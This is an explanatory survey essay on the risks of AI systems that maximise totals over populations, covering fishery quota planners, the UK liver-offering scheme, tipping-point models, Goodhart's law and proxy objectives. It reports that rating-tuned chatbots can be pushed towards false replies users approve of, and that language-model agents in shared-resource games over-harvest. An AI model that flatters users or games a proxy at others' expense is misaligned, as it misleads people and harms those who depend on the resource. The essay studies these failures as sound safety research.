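# Limiting risk in AI systems that maximise totals over a population

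## What it means to maximise a total over a population, and what counts as safe

Some AI systems assign a number to each person they affect, add up the numbers and take the action with the largest total. The number may stand for years of life, a share of a fish catch or a rating of a chatbot's reply. Maximising such a total can exhaust a resource, expose everyone to the same disaster or leave a few people with nothing. Several fields study how that happens and how to prevent it, but no single research programme joins their work together. Welfare economists ask how to combine many people's interests into one measure, and population ethicists ask what happens to that measure when the number of people can change. Sustainability scientists study how far people can draw on a resource before it fails. Researchers in AI alignment and safe reinforcement learning, which trains software by trial and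 reward, design systems that pursue a goal within limits.

### Three systems that add people up

A planner that sets fishing quotas receives an estimate of the fish stock each year and announces how much the fleet may catch. *Power and accountability in reinforcement learning applications to environmental policy* (2022) describes this task for a learning program in a simulated fishery. The program picks a quota, the simulator returns the new stock and the harvest, and the goal is to maximise the expected total harvest over time. Such a program need not ruin the fishery. In another simulation, from *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Conservation Decisions* (2021), a neural network learned to stop all fishing when the stock fell too low, and its cumulative reward over 100 simulated runs was indistinguishable from that of the mathematically optimal rule. Both programs add catches over years rather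 than over people, but the total becomes a total over a population once households divide the catch.

Since March 2018, the UK health service has used software to offer livers from donors who died of brain death to patients on a single national list. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, the service expected this to increase the life-years gained from donated livers and reduce deaths on the waiting list. As Narayanan, Wang and colleagues explain in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, the software uses 28 facts about the donor and patient to predict how long each patient would live with this liver and how long without a transplant. It ranks patients by the difference, called the net benefit, and the patient at the top gets the offer. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* reports that,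 in an earlier simulation comparing ranking by net benefit, need and utility, ranking by net benefit reduced waiting-list deaths and produced the most life-years.

The third system is a chatbot tuned on user ratings. Users mark replies as good or bad, the developer trains a second model to predict those marks, and further training pushes the chatbot towards replies with higher predicted marks. This training raises the average mark over a large pool of conversations, which amounts to maximising a sum over users even if nobody writes that sum down. A mark is a looser measure than a weight of fish, because a user can approve of a false reply.

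### Objectives, policies and time

Write u1 for the first person's score, u2 for the second's, and so on up to person N. A summed objective is then

U = u1 + u2 + ... + uN.

An aggregate is a rule that turns many individual scores into one number, such as their sum, their average or the lowest score. The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding, but designers do not have to accept it. In the slides *Social Environment Design (SED)*, on AI policymaking, the agents in a simulated society vote on which aggregate the policymaker should use. As long as the population stays the same, the sum and the average rank every option alike, since the average is the sum divided by the population size. *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (Berdoz and Wattenhofer, 2024) uses the average where a utilitarian would often use the sum, but this doesn't affect the ranking because its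 population is fixed.

Reinforcement learning has terms for describing decisions that repeat over time. The state is everything about the world at a given moment that affects what happens next. An action is what the system does in a state, and a policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

| System | State | Action | Score per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quota planner | Size of the fish stock | This year's quota | Share of the catch |
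| Liver allocator | The waiting list and the donated liver | Which patient gets the offer | Predicted survival gained |
| Chatbot | The conversation so far | The next reply | The user's rating |

The discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a score once for each period it lies in the future. With a factor of 0.9, a catch ten seasons from now counts for about 35 per cent of the same catch today. An action's results also depend on chance, so the system maximises an expected total, which is the average total over possible futures, weighted by their probabilities.

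How much weight an objective gives the future can matter more than anything else in it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) includes a simulated fishery whose manager maximises each period's profit and ignores how the catch affects the stock, which is equivalent to using a discount factor of zero. The stock is gone within roughly fifteen steps, but it does not collapse under a crude rule that takes the same modest harvest every period.

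Organ allocation has a milder version of the problem. Anagnostides, Sollie and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Optimization for Dynamic Heart Transplant Allocation*, built a simulator from US transplant records and tested a policy of giving each heart to the patient who would gain the most years from it. That policy beat the current US rules by a wide margin, but policies that also considered future matches did better still. When a heart suits both a patient with blood type O and one with type AB, it is sometimes better to give it to the type O patient, because the type AB patient will be easier to match later.

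### A fishery with two choices

A small invented fishery makes these terms concrete. An AI manages it on behalf of 1,000 households. Each season the AI chooses between two actions:

- Cautious fishing gives every household 0.5 units and carries no risk.
- Intensive fishing gives every household 1 unit, with a 10 per cent chance that the stock then collapses for good.

Households land the season's catch before any collapse, so they keep it. After a collapse, everyone gets 0 from the next season on, whatever the AI does. The discount factor is 0.9. There are two states, a living stock and a collapsed one, and a policy only has to specify how to fish while the stock is alive.

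All the households here are alike, and a collapse strikes them all together, so the risk does not average out over the population as a thousand separate household misfortunes would. Such collapses have happened under human managers. *Sustainable and Optimal Harvesting in a Seasonally Harvested Fishery* (2026) cites the Atlantic cod fishery off Newfoundland, which failed in the early 1990s. Treating a collapse as permanent is a simplification. *Using machine learning to inform harvest control rule design* (Montealegre-Mora, Boettiger and colleagues, 2024) notes that Alberta's walleye lakes recovered from collapse, partly because of rare years in which very large numbers of young fish survived.

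### Safe regions and overshoot

A safe region is the set of states of the world, or of distributions over people, that the designers have declared acceptable. In the invented fishery, the obvious choice is every state in which the stock is alive. The designers might also add a condition on the distribution, such as that no household may fall below 0.3 units a season. They have to specify the safe region separately because it does not follow from the objective.

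Overshoot means leaving the safe region because doing so raises the objective. A fishery planner overshoots when it has the facts right, accepts a chance of collapse because the extra catch is worth more to the total, and the stock then collapses. It is not overshoot if a stock leaves the safe region through misfortune, such as the warming waters that recently reduced the Pacific cod in the Gulf of Alaska, or through a mistake, such as misreading a survey and setting the quota too high.

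Berdoz and Wattenhofer instead define safety in terms of future welfare. They call a state destructive if no policy can secure a set minimum of expected welfare from there on, even if the state brings high satisfaction at first. A collapsed fishery is destructive by this test for any minimum above zero. An advantage of this definition is that nobody needs to list the dangerous states in advance. However, the result depends on how welfare is aggregated. If welfare means the average, a state in which a hundred households starve can pass the test as long as the other nine hundred do well enough.

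A bounded-risk design limits the probability or size of the harm a system can cause, however much the system could add to its total by causing more. This rules out the most natural fix, which is to subtract a penalty from the objective when something bad happens. Suppose the designers subtract 1,000 units if a fish stock collapses. A planner facing a 10 per cent risk of collapse then has an expected penalty of 100 units, so it will accept the risk for any extra catch worth more than that. A hard constraint excludes every policy that exceeds the limit, however large the catch.

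### What exactly the bound limits

Designers who call a system bounded may mean a bound on the value of the objective, the probability of harm or the state of the world. A bound on one of these does not guarantee a bound on the others.

The value of the objective is bounded in the invented fishery. Each household scores between 0 and 1, so a season's total lies between 0 and 1,000, and the discounted total over all time cannot exceed 10,000. Berdoz and Wattenhofer likewise assume that everyone's utility lies between a fixed minimum and maximum. These bounds rule out gambles on astronomically large prizes, but they don't prevent the fishery from collapsing, because a collapsed fishery scores 0, which is within the range.

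A bound on value can itself do harm, as in the UK liver scheme, whose software counts survival over five years only. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a 30-year-old would live 3 years without a transplant and 40 with one, and a 65-year-old 1 year without and 12 with. The real gains are 37 years and 11. Under a five-year limit they become 2 and 4, and the older patient goes first. Narayanan and colleagues report that the developers chose five years because longer follow-up data were not readily available, and that a patient group had objected in 2015, before the scheme started. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint response from seven patient organisations, repeated the objection and added that life-years leave out how badly people live while they wait. PSC Support's *NLOS* statement of September 2025 backed a draft official recommendation to stop using age as an unadjusted variable.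 Narayanan and colleagues nevertheless accept that the scheme has saved more lives than the system it replaced.

A bound on the probability of harm needs to specify a period of time. A 1 per cent risk each season adds up to a 63 per cent chance of at least one disaster over a hundred seasons. Berdoz and Wattenhofer prove that designers can keep the probability of a destructive decision below any level they choose, given a model of how society responds to each action. That level applies to each decision, so a system that makes decisions often would need a very low one.

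A bound on the state of the world is meant to forbid certain conditions outright. Canada's default precautionary rule for fisheries, which Montealegre-Mora and colleagues tested on simulated walleye, closes the fishery when the surveyed stock falls below a lower limit and lets the fishing rate rise linearly with the stock between that limit and a higher one. In their version, the limits are 40 and 80 per cent of the average stock under the best constant fishing rate. Because the rule controls only fishing, a run of bad years for young fish can still carry the stock below the lower limit. The manager may also learn of this late, since surveys are inexact (the simulation gives them a typical error of 10 per cent).

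### What a sum leaves out

If each of the 1,000 households in the fishery gets 0.5 units, the total is 500. The total is also 500 if half the households get 1 unit each and the rest get nothing, or if one household gets all 500. A system that maximises the total ranks these three outcomes equally, and ranks all of them below a plan that gives 900 households 0.6 units each and the other 100 nothing, because that plan totals 540.

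Welfare economists examine this property by considering a transfer of welfare from a better-off person to a worse-off one. The first person may end up worse off than the second, but by no more than the original gap. The Pigou–Dalton principle requires that such a transfer never count as a change for the worse. The sum meets this requirement because the transfer leaves the total unchanged. For the same reason, it fails a stronger form of the principle, which requires the transfer to count as an improvement.

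Defenders of adding rightly point out that a planner that adds up welfare will often send fish to hungry households, because a unit of fish does more for them than for full ones. But this depends on the scores measuring welfare. A planner that adds up kilograms has no such reason to favour equality, and kilograms are much easier to measure than welfare.

A total also doesn't depend on how catches are spread over time. Catches of 10 and 0 in successive years have the same total as 5 and 5. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues compared total harvest with an objective that raises each year's catch to the power 0.6 before adding. Under that objective, the steady pair scores higher, at about 5.3 compared with 4.0 for the uneven pair.

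A sum also doesn't show whether the people who lose are the ones who gain. Someone who has a painful operation for the sake of later health receives the benefit herself, while the 100 households shut out of the fishery get nothing back, but the arithmetic is the same in both cases. Moral philosophers discuss this difference as the separateness of persons. It does not by itself rule out ever letting one person lose for another, since when there are too few livers, offering one to a patient means refusing it to the others. The objection to such trade-offs is stronger when the same group keeps losing.

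Designers can add fairness to the objective as another goal. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between overall results of a heart-allocation system, inferred how much weight they gave to survival, equity and other goals, and optimised a policy for the weighted total. This policy did better than the current US rules on nearly every goal, and it reached 95 per cent of the best score possible with hindsight, against 66 per cent for those rules. But the objective is still a sum, now over goals, so a large enough gain in survival can outweigh any loss of equity. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that much of the appeal of such totals is convenience, as utilitarian reasoning is easier to calculate and automation therefore favours it. They want the public to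 decide on it democratically first.

### Ways to fail and kinds of remedy

Maximising a total over a population can go wrong in four ways. The policy that maximises the total may risk collapse, even when the system measures the right thing. The system may mismeasure the total and drive up a proxy (the quantity it can measure) where the proxy no longer matches what the designers care about. The system may be able to change the population, and so raise the total by altering who exists to be counted. Or the largest total may require sacrificing a minority.

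The remedies also fall into four kinds. Designers can replace the sum with an aggregate that gives more weight to the worst off. They can cap the total, or treat a risk that affects everyone at once as worse than the same risk spread over separate people. They can impose constraints that hold however large the gain from breaking them. Or they can weaken the optimisation, for example by soft maximisation, in which the system chooses better-scoring actions more often but doesn't always choose the best.

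## How maximising the right total can still end in collapse

A planner can read its surveys correctly, pursue the right goal and still destroy a resource. In the invented fishery of 1,000 households, the score is the catch that people actually receive, and the planner knows the exact risk of collapse. Even so, the policy with the highest expected total eventually wipes out the stock, more likely than not within seven seasons.

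### Solving the invented fishery

Write V for the discounted catch that one household can expect from intensive fishing while the stock is alive. This season brings 1 unit. With probability 0.9 the stock survives and the household can again expect V next season, which the discount factor reduces to 0.9V today. With probability 0.1 the stock collapses and the household gets nothing more. So

V = 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × V, which gives V = 1 / (1 − 0.81) = 5.26.

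Cautious fishing yields a certain 0.5 units every season, which is worth 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5. The maximiser therefore fishes intensively. It gains nothing by starting cautiously and switching later, because the choice and its odds are the same every season while the stock survives.

Under this policy, the probability that the stock survives 20 seasons is 0.9^20, or about 0.12. The planner overshoots for an advantage of 0.26 units per household, slightly more than a household gets from half a season of cautious fishing.

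The number of households does not change which total is larger. For 1,000 households the two totals are 5,263 and 5,000, and for a million they are 5.26 million and 5 million. Each extra household increases the loss from a collapse and the gain from intensive fishing in the same proportion.

Which fishing policy is worth more depends on the discount factor, g. Intensive fishing is worth 1 / (1 − 0.9g) per household and cautious fishing 0.5 / (1 − g), so cautious fishing is worth more when g is above about 0.91.

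| Discount factor | Intensive fishing | Cautious fishing | The maximiser's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 3.57 | 2.50 | Intensive |
| 0.90 | 5.26 | 5.00 | Intensive |
| 0.95 | 6.90 | 10.00 | Cautious |
| 0.99 | 9.17 | 50.00 | Cautious |

If a designer raised the discount factor from 0.90 to 0.95, the planner would preserve the fish, even though nothing about the fish had changed. Designers may well choose the factor for unrelated reasons. *Deterministic limit of temporal difference reinforcement learning for stochastic games* (Barfuss, Donges and Kurths, 2019) explains that researchers mostly discount in this way because it is mathematically convenient and keeps preferences consistent over time. A factor of 0.91 is not safe in general. If cautious fishing brought 0.3 units instead of 0.5, the planner would choose it only with a factor above 0.96.

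### Optimal, sustainable and safe policies

Barfuss, Donges and colleagues (2018) solved a more general version of this problem in *When optimization for governing human-environment tipping elements is neither sustainable nor safe*. A tipping element is a system with a tipping point, which *Tipping points and cascading transitions* describes as a threshold beyond which a tiny push produces a large change.

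The model has one agent and an environment that is either prosperous or degraded. In the prosperous state, low pressure on the environment brings a reward L and carries no risk of collapse. High pressure brings a reward H, usually larger than L, if the environment survives. With probability c the environment collapses instead, and the agent gets nothing for that step. The agent also gets nothing while the environment is degraded. The environment recovers with probability q per step under low pressure and never recovers under high pressure.

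A risky policy applies high pressure whenever the environment is prosperous, and a cautious policy always applies low pressure. Both use low pressure after a collapse. The value of a policy is its expected discounted reward divided by the sum of the discount weights, so it reads as an average reward per step. The authors then define three standards:

- A policy is optimal if, from every state, its value is at least as high as that of any other policy.
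- A policy is sustainable if every state the agent eventually visits has a value of at least some minimum, which people have to choose on ethical grounds.
- A policy is safe if every state the agent eventually visits lies in the safe operating space, the authors' name for the safe region. In their model this contains only the prosperous state.

The definition of sustainability follows the 1987 Brundtland report, which called for development that meets present needs without sacrificing the ability to meet future ones. Because a state's value includes the rewards expected later, a collapsed environment can count as acceptable if it is likely to recover soon and the agent gives the future enough weight, but the definition of safety makes no such allowance.

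With discount factor g, the risky policy has this value in the prosperous state:

H × (1 − c) × (1 − g(1 − q)) / (1 − g(1 − c − q)).

The cautious policy is simply worth L there. The risky policy is optimal whenever its value exceeds L.

A small change in timing can determine which policy has the higher value. In the invented fishery, households keep the catch from the season in which the stock collapses, but the agent in this model loses that season's reward. If the households lost it too, intensive fishing would be worth 4.74 units instead of 5.26, and a planner with a discount factor of 0.9 would fish cautiously.

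Barfuss and colleagues found that none of the three standards (optimality, sustainability and safety) guarantees another. All eight combinations of meeting or failing them occur in the model. The result is mathematically exact, but the model is deliberately simple.

| Policy | When it is optimal | When it is sustainable | When it is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | Collapse is unlikely enough, the discount factor is low enough, or both | Collapse is unlikely enough and the discount factor is high enough | Never |
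| Cautious | Collapse is likely enough, the discount factor is high enough, or both | L is at least the chosen minimum | Always |

Optimality and safety conflict whenever the risky policy has the higher value. Sustainability and safety can also conflict. If L is below the minimum, the cautious policy keeps the environment prosperous forever but never gives people enough. An example would be a fishery that never collapses because almost nobody is allowed to fish in it.

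In another test, all five of the model's parameters were drawn uniformly from the range 0 to 1. The three standards agreed on the policy in about 45 per cent of cases. Where they disagreed, the most common outcome was a policy that was optimal but neither sustainable nor safe. This shows that the conflict doesn't depend on a few odd parameter values, though a uniform draw can't be used to estimate how often the conflict occurs in the real world.

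To relate the model to real systems, they converted rough timescales into yearly probabilities. For farmland, they assumed about 100 years to degradation, using the wheatbelt of Western Australia as a guide, and about 300 years to recovery. With a discount factor of 0.97 and L at half of H, both near the middle of the ranges they considered, the risky policy has a value of 0.77H, against 0.5H for the cautious one. Once the land has degraded, the value falls to 0.07H. The maximiser therefore chooses the risky policy, despite a 63 per cent chance of degradation within a century.

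For the climate, they took recovery to be almost impossible. If business as usual would trigger a collapse within about 20 years, all three standards favour caution. At about 50 years or more, maximising welfare is likely to favour the risky policy. A maximiser is more willing to risk a slower collapse because discounting shrinks a distant loss. Fisheries, with about 20 years to collapse and 50 to recovery, gave no clear answer. They offer these cases as illustrations and say that treating the whole climate as one tipping element is a huge simplification.

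### Planners that learn

The formulas describe a planner that finds the best policy exactly. Researchers have also trained neural networks to manage shared resources, and these networks may not behave like that planner.

In an early example, *Deep reinforcement learning in World-Earth system models to discover sustainable management strategies*, Strnad, Barfuss and colleagues (2019) started from the conflict between welfare and safety and looked for policies that stay within set boundaries. They trained a network in two simplified simulations of the climate and the world economy. The smaller simulation tracks atmospheric carbon, economic output and knowledge of renewable energy, and the agent can tax carbon, subsidise renewables, do both or do neither. The boundaries were a maximum of 345 gigatonnes for the model's stock of carbon and a minimum of 40 trillion dollars a year for economic output.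 The larger simulation tracks seven quantities and adds the option of protecting nature.

In both simulations the agent learned policies that led to sustainable conditions, and the timing of the tax and the subsidies was crucial. So a learning program can find a safe path when its designers have defined safety. But neither simulation contains chance events, so the agent never had to decide whether to take a profitable gamble.

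Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, tested a summed objective on people. Four players depend on a pool of 200 units. Each round, an allocator divides some or all of the pool among them, and each player keeps part of their share and returns the rest. The returned units grow by 40 per cent, but the pool can't exceed 200 units, and an empty pool stays empty. The researchers built neural networks that imitated human players, then used them to train an AI allocator to maximise the total the four players kept over 40 rounds.

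Forty groups of new human players then played under the AI allocator, and 40 under each of three fixed rules. One rule gave everyone an equal share, one gave shares in proportion to what each player had last returned, and one mixed the two. The total under the AI allocator was about 150 per cent greater than under the best fixed rule, the proportional one. The AI allocator also spread the gains more evenly. Its Gini coefficient, where 0 means perfect equality, was just over 0.2, compared with almost 0.4 for the proportional rule.

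The pool survived only slightly more often under the AI allocator. At least one player was still active at the end of 65 per cent of its games, compared with 60 per cent under the proportional rule. A system can therefore raise the total enormously while barely improving the odds that the resource survives. The AI allocator did keep more players active, with all four remaining at the end of 55 per cent of its surviving games, whereas the proportional rule never kept all four to the end.

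The AI allocator's policy was intelligible. It shared more equally when the pool was full and became stricter when the pool ran low. It typically cut off players who returned nothing for one to five rounds, then readmitted them with a generous offer. Koster and colleagues wrote a simple rule that also shared more equally when the pool was larger. In a second experiment, this rule matched the AI's total with less inequality. A retrained AI allocator later achieved a higher total than the rule, but again with more inequality. The players preferred the simple rule, which they judged fairer and easier to understand.

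The arithmetic of the game helps to explain why maximising a sum did so well here. If the allocator hands out a full pool and everyone keeps 29 per cent, the pool refills completely. That yields about 57 units a round, or nearly 2,300 over 40 rounds, while emptying the pool at once yields 200. Preserving the resource was by far the best way to raise the total. The experiment is good evidence that a summed objective can sustain a resource when conservation gives the higher total, but it did not test what the allocator would do if letting the resource collapse gave a higher one.

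### When separate agents share a resource

Each household could also have its own AI agent decide how much to take. Then no system maximises the total, and a collapse can result from each agent pursuing its own household's share.

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, built GovSim to study this. Five agents, each run by a language model, fish a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. The fish left each month double, up to that limit, so the group can safely take 50 tons from a full lake. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the fishery collapses. The agents choose their catches privately and then discuss them. Two other scenarios apply the same arithmetic to a pasture and a polluted river. GPT-4o did best of the 15 models tested, with its groups sustaining the resource for all 12 months in 53.3 per cent of runs. Many weaker models exhausted it in the first month.

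*Cooperate or Collapse* traced most failures to poor reasoning about long-term effects. Survival improved when the agents were prompted to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) found that large models could cooperate with or without this prompt, while smaller ones failed without it. However, experiments with newer models don't support the idea that the problem disappears as models improve.

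Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, replaced the fish with a shared reserve of electricity. Four copies of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3 drew on it for 24 rounds and could not communicate. The researchers instructed each agent to keep its own supply going and warned that heavy use could reduce future capacity for the whole group, but did not ask the agents to conserve or cooperate. They held demand constant and varied how fast the reserve refilled.

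All three models fully or almost fully preserved the reserve when it could refill fast enough to meet the agents' needs. When demand exceeded the maximum refill rate by 20 per cent, the reserve averaged 39 to 58 per cent below the level at which it refills fastest. The agents could have avoided this by cutting some of their flexible demand or contributing more of their daytime surplus.

The researchers also calculated what ideal maximisers would do. With a discount factor of 0.95, both a planner maximising the group's summed benefit and four self-interested users would sustain the reserve in every condition. With a factor of 0.90, the self-interested users would run it down by about as much as the language models did. In the invented fishery, raising the factor from 0.90 to 0.95 also happens to make the difference between collapse and survival, though the two models have different dynamics.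 The language models had no explicit discount factor, so the comparison shows only that their groups behaved as impatient users would.

Group size matters here in a way it did not for a single planner. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, had three language models write strategies for social dilemmas, including a shared-resource game, under either selfish or public-spirited instructions. They then simulated 512 users who tended to copy whichever combination of model and instruction earned more. In the larger groups, selfish strategies came to dominate and total welfare fell.

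Even agents that can see a collapse coming may fail to prevent it. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let five agents in a GovSim fishery write laws as computer code and vote on them. Rehm tested eight models in 40 runs per condition and counted a run as a success if the group lasted 12 rounds and no agent starved. When the lake could feed everyone, lawmaking raised the success rate from 52.5 to 75 per cent, although the difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. In another condition, the lake shrank until it could feed only four agents, and the success rate was 2.5 per cent with lawmaking and zero without it.

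The agents had often drafted laws that would reduce demand by removing a member, but laws whose preview named that member passed only 1.6 per cent of the time. When one agent could enact laws alone, every such law passed, but success rose only to 15 per cent. Adding a reserve of 100 units in a common treasury raised success to 27.5 per cent, as did giving the models more time to reason. Ten of the eleven successes with the treasury kept all five agents, while every success with extra reasoning came from shrinking the group. A score based only on whether the group survives without starvation would be the same for both.

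### Would a patient planner be enough?

The argument that the planner in the invented fishery fails only because it discounts the future too heavily depends on features that other cases lack. On this argument, a planner with a high discount factor and a correct model would fish cautiously and need no further safeguard. The results at a factor of 0.95 support this, as does the success of Koster and colleagues' AI allocator, whose objective counted all 40 rounds equally, but both cases have those features.

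A more patient planner accepts less risk of collapse, but still accepts some. When intensive fishing pays twice as much as cautious fishing, the planner chooses it whenever the chance of collapse per season is below (1 − g) / g, where g is the discount factor. That limit is about 11 per cent when g is 0.9 and about 1 per cent when g is 0.99. If g is 0.99 and the risk is exactly 1 per cent per season, intensive fishing is worth 50.25 units per household and cautious fishing 50, so the planner fishes intensively even though the stock will probably collapse within 100 seasons.

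The prospect of recovery can make collapse worth risking even for a planner that doesn't discount future rewards. Suppose that, in the model Barfuss and colleagues solved, the collapse probability is 0.1, the recovery probability is 0.2, and the cautious reward is half the risky reward, H. Without discounting, the risky policy averages 0.6H per step and the cautious policy 0.5H. The planner therefore chooses the risky policy, and the environment spends a third of its time degraded. Barfuss and colleagues note that the conflicts between their three standards persist without discounting.

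An end date has a similar effect. The shared-resource game that Willis and colleagues use has no discounting and no chance of accidental collapse, but the total payoff over 20 rounds is highest when everyone shows restraint for 19 rounds and then strips the stock in the last. By the game's formulas, each player then gets 42 units, compared with 40 for restraint throughout. In the invented fishery, a planner that counted only the next 30 seasons, all equally, would fish cautiously for the first 23 and intensively for the last seven. The chance of collapse by the end would be 52 per cent. Real fisheries have no final season, but designers usually train or evaluate a planner over a finite period.

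Designers can remove both the end date and the discount factor by maximising the long-run average reward, one of the alternatives that Barfuss, Donges and Kurths mention. This works if collapse is permanent and cautious fishing is perfectly safe, because any policy that keeps risking collapse has a long-run average of zero. But if cautious fishing also carries some risk, however small, every policy that keeps people fishing averages zero too, and the objective gives the planner no reason to prefer a safer policy.

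Getting the model right is just as hard. At a discount factor of 0.95, the planner fishes intensively if it estimates the risk of collapse at less than about 5.3 per cent a season, so it would overfish if it estimated the risk at 5 per cent when the true risk was 10 per cent.

Patience is still useful, because in many cases it is the only difference between a planner that conserves and one that does not. But it affects survival only through the total being maximised, and a different payoff or recovery rate can reverse the result. Designers who want survival regardless of the payoff have to require it separately, for instance by limiting the probability of collapse. Barfuss and colleagues suggest maximising welfare only among policies that are already safe and sustainable, and add that a society might prefer the most resilient of these to the most profitable.

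## How errors in the measured total grow under optimisation

The planner in the invented fishery knew exactly how much fish every household received. A real planner has to rely on estimates from sources such as surveys, landing records or ratings. An estimate can track welfare closely across ordinary policies and still mislead a planner that picks the policy with the highest estimate. Policies rank highly partly because they are good and partly because their welfare is overestimated, and the overestimate tends to grow as the planner searches more policies.

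### Shared errors and independent errors

Suppose the planner surveys households about 1,000 fishing policies, and each household's answer is off by about 1 unit in either direction. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel in the average. The typical error of the average (its standard deviation) is 1 divided by the square root of the number of households, which is 0.1 for 100 households and 0.001 for a million.

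An error that every household shares does not cancel out when their welfare is added up. Suppose the planner measures welfare by the weight of fish caught, and some policies bring in heavy species that feed people poorly. Weight then overstates each household's welfare under those policies, and the error per household is as large for a million households as for a hundred. This affects the ranking of policies only because the error differs between them; a scale that added the same amount to every catch would leave the ranking unchanged.

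Suppose that all 1,000 policies are equally good, and that the shared error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of 1,000 draws lies, on average, 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The top-scoring policy therefore looks about 0.32 units per household better than it is, and surveying more households hardly reduces this error.

| Households surveyed | Overstatement with independent errors only | Overstatement with a shared error as well |
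|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 0.33 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.003 | 0.32 |

This can happen even when the households' errors are only weakly correlated. If individual errors have a standard deviation of 1 and the correlation between any two households' errors is 0.01, the error in the average still has a standard deviation of about 0.1 in a very large population.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, recommend treating estimates of a policy's value sceptically, by combining each one with what the planner expected before measuring anything. Suppose the planner expects a policy to be worth 0.5 units, give or take 0.1. A familiar policy scores 0.6 with a typical error of 0.05, and a novel one scores 0.8 with a typical error of 0.2. The standard Bayesian correction reduces these scores to 0.58 and 0.56, so the familiar policy now ranks first. The correction works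 only if the planner knows roughly how large the errors are.

A planner can overestimate the top-scoring policy and still choose well. If the policies are equally good, picking the top scorer loses no welfare. If true welfare varies between policies with a standard deviation of 0.2, the top scorer appears 0.72 units better than the average policy and is actually 0.58 better. The overstatement has shrunk to about 0.14, in line with Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their simulated figures, in which disappointment falls as the options' true values move further apart. Inflated estimates become dangerous when a planner weighs them against a risk. In the invented fishery, intensive fishing was worth only 0.26 units more per household than cautious fishing, so an illusory gain of 0.32 could by itself lead a planner to risk the fish stock.

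### Goodhart's law and very large errors

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, in work on monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave Goodhart's law its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, formalise the law by writing the measured score as the true goal plus an error. They prove that what happens to the goal as the planner considers only the top 10 per cent of scores, then the top 1 per cent, and so on, depends heavily on how often very large errors occur.

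If errors follow a bell curve, very large ones are extremely rare. Searching a million policies instead of a thousand makes the largest expected error only 1.5 times as large. If errors follow a power law, a few can be enormous. For example, if doubling the size of an error makes it eight times rarer, the same increase in search makes the largest expected error about ten times as large.

Bell-curve errors are fairly harmless when the goal also follows a bell curve and varies more than the error. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this case benign. They find that the true goal keeps rising as selection tightens, even though its correlation with the score fades to zero among the top options. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that the true goal plateaus when it has an upper limit and the errors follow an exponential distribution, which produces extreme values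 more often than a bell curve does. Past a certain point, a higher score reflects only a larger error. If the errors follow a power law with more extreme values than the goal has, tighter selection eventually makes the true goal worse.

How much worse the outcome gets depends on whether the errors are related to welfare. If welfare has an upper limit and the errors are independent of it, huge errors are as likely for good policies as for bad ones, so a planner that picks the most extreme score gets a policy about as good as one drawn at random. The outcome is worse than that only if the largest errors favour bad policies. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct such a case, in which the expected goal falls without limit even though the error averages zero at every level of the goal. In another, by Majka and El-Mhamdi, the goal falls to its minimum, and falls faster when the errors have fewer extreme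 values. The frequency of large errors therefore doesn't determine by itself how far the goal falls. In a fishery, errors could be linked to welfare in this way because a policy that strips the breeding stock produces a record catch this year and very little afterwards.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rule of thumb for errors with many extreme values. If the score and the goal have a correlation of 0.9 across all options, selecting a smaller share than the top 49 per cent can be counterproductive. At a correlation of 0.99 the limit is 14 per cent, and safely selecting the top 1 per cent requires a correlation of 0.99995. By the same formula, picking the best of 1,000 policies would require about 0.9999995. Selection can be much stricter when the errors follow a bell curve. With a correlation of 0.99, their approximation then puts the limit at around one option in 50 billion.

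### When the score leaves something out

A score can also omit something people care about. This error is fully shared, because the score misses the same thing for everyone. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this by describing the world as a list of attributes, such as catch, water quality and free time. Welfare rises with every attribute. Resources are limited, so a planner that has used them all can raise one attribute only by lowering another. The designers give the planner a proxy that counts some attributes and ignores the rest, and the planner raises the proxy as far as resources allow.

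Under these assumptions, if the planner settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the planner could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an included attribute, and score higher, so the state would not be final.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a recommender feed that has four attributes, but two are enough to show how it works. Suppose welfare is fish catch plus water quality, where neither can fall below 0 and the sum of their squares is at most 100. The proxy counts only the catch.

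| Catch (the proxy) | Water quality | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 9.6 | 12.4 |
| 6.0 | 8.0 | 14.0 |
| 7.1 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 8.0 | 6.0 | 14.0 |
| 9.6 | 2.8 | 12.4 |
| 10.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |

At first the proxy works, and welfare rises with the catch. Welfare peaks when the two attributes are equal and then falls, while the proxy keeps rising. Gaining the last 0.4 units of catch lowers water quality by 2.8 units. A designer who tested the planner only over the first three rows would see welfare rise every time the proxy rose.

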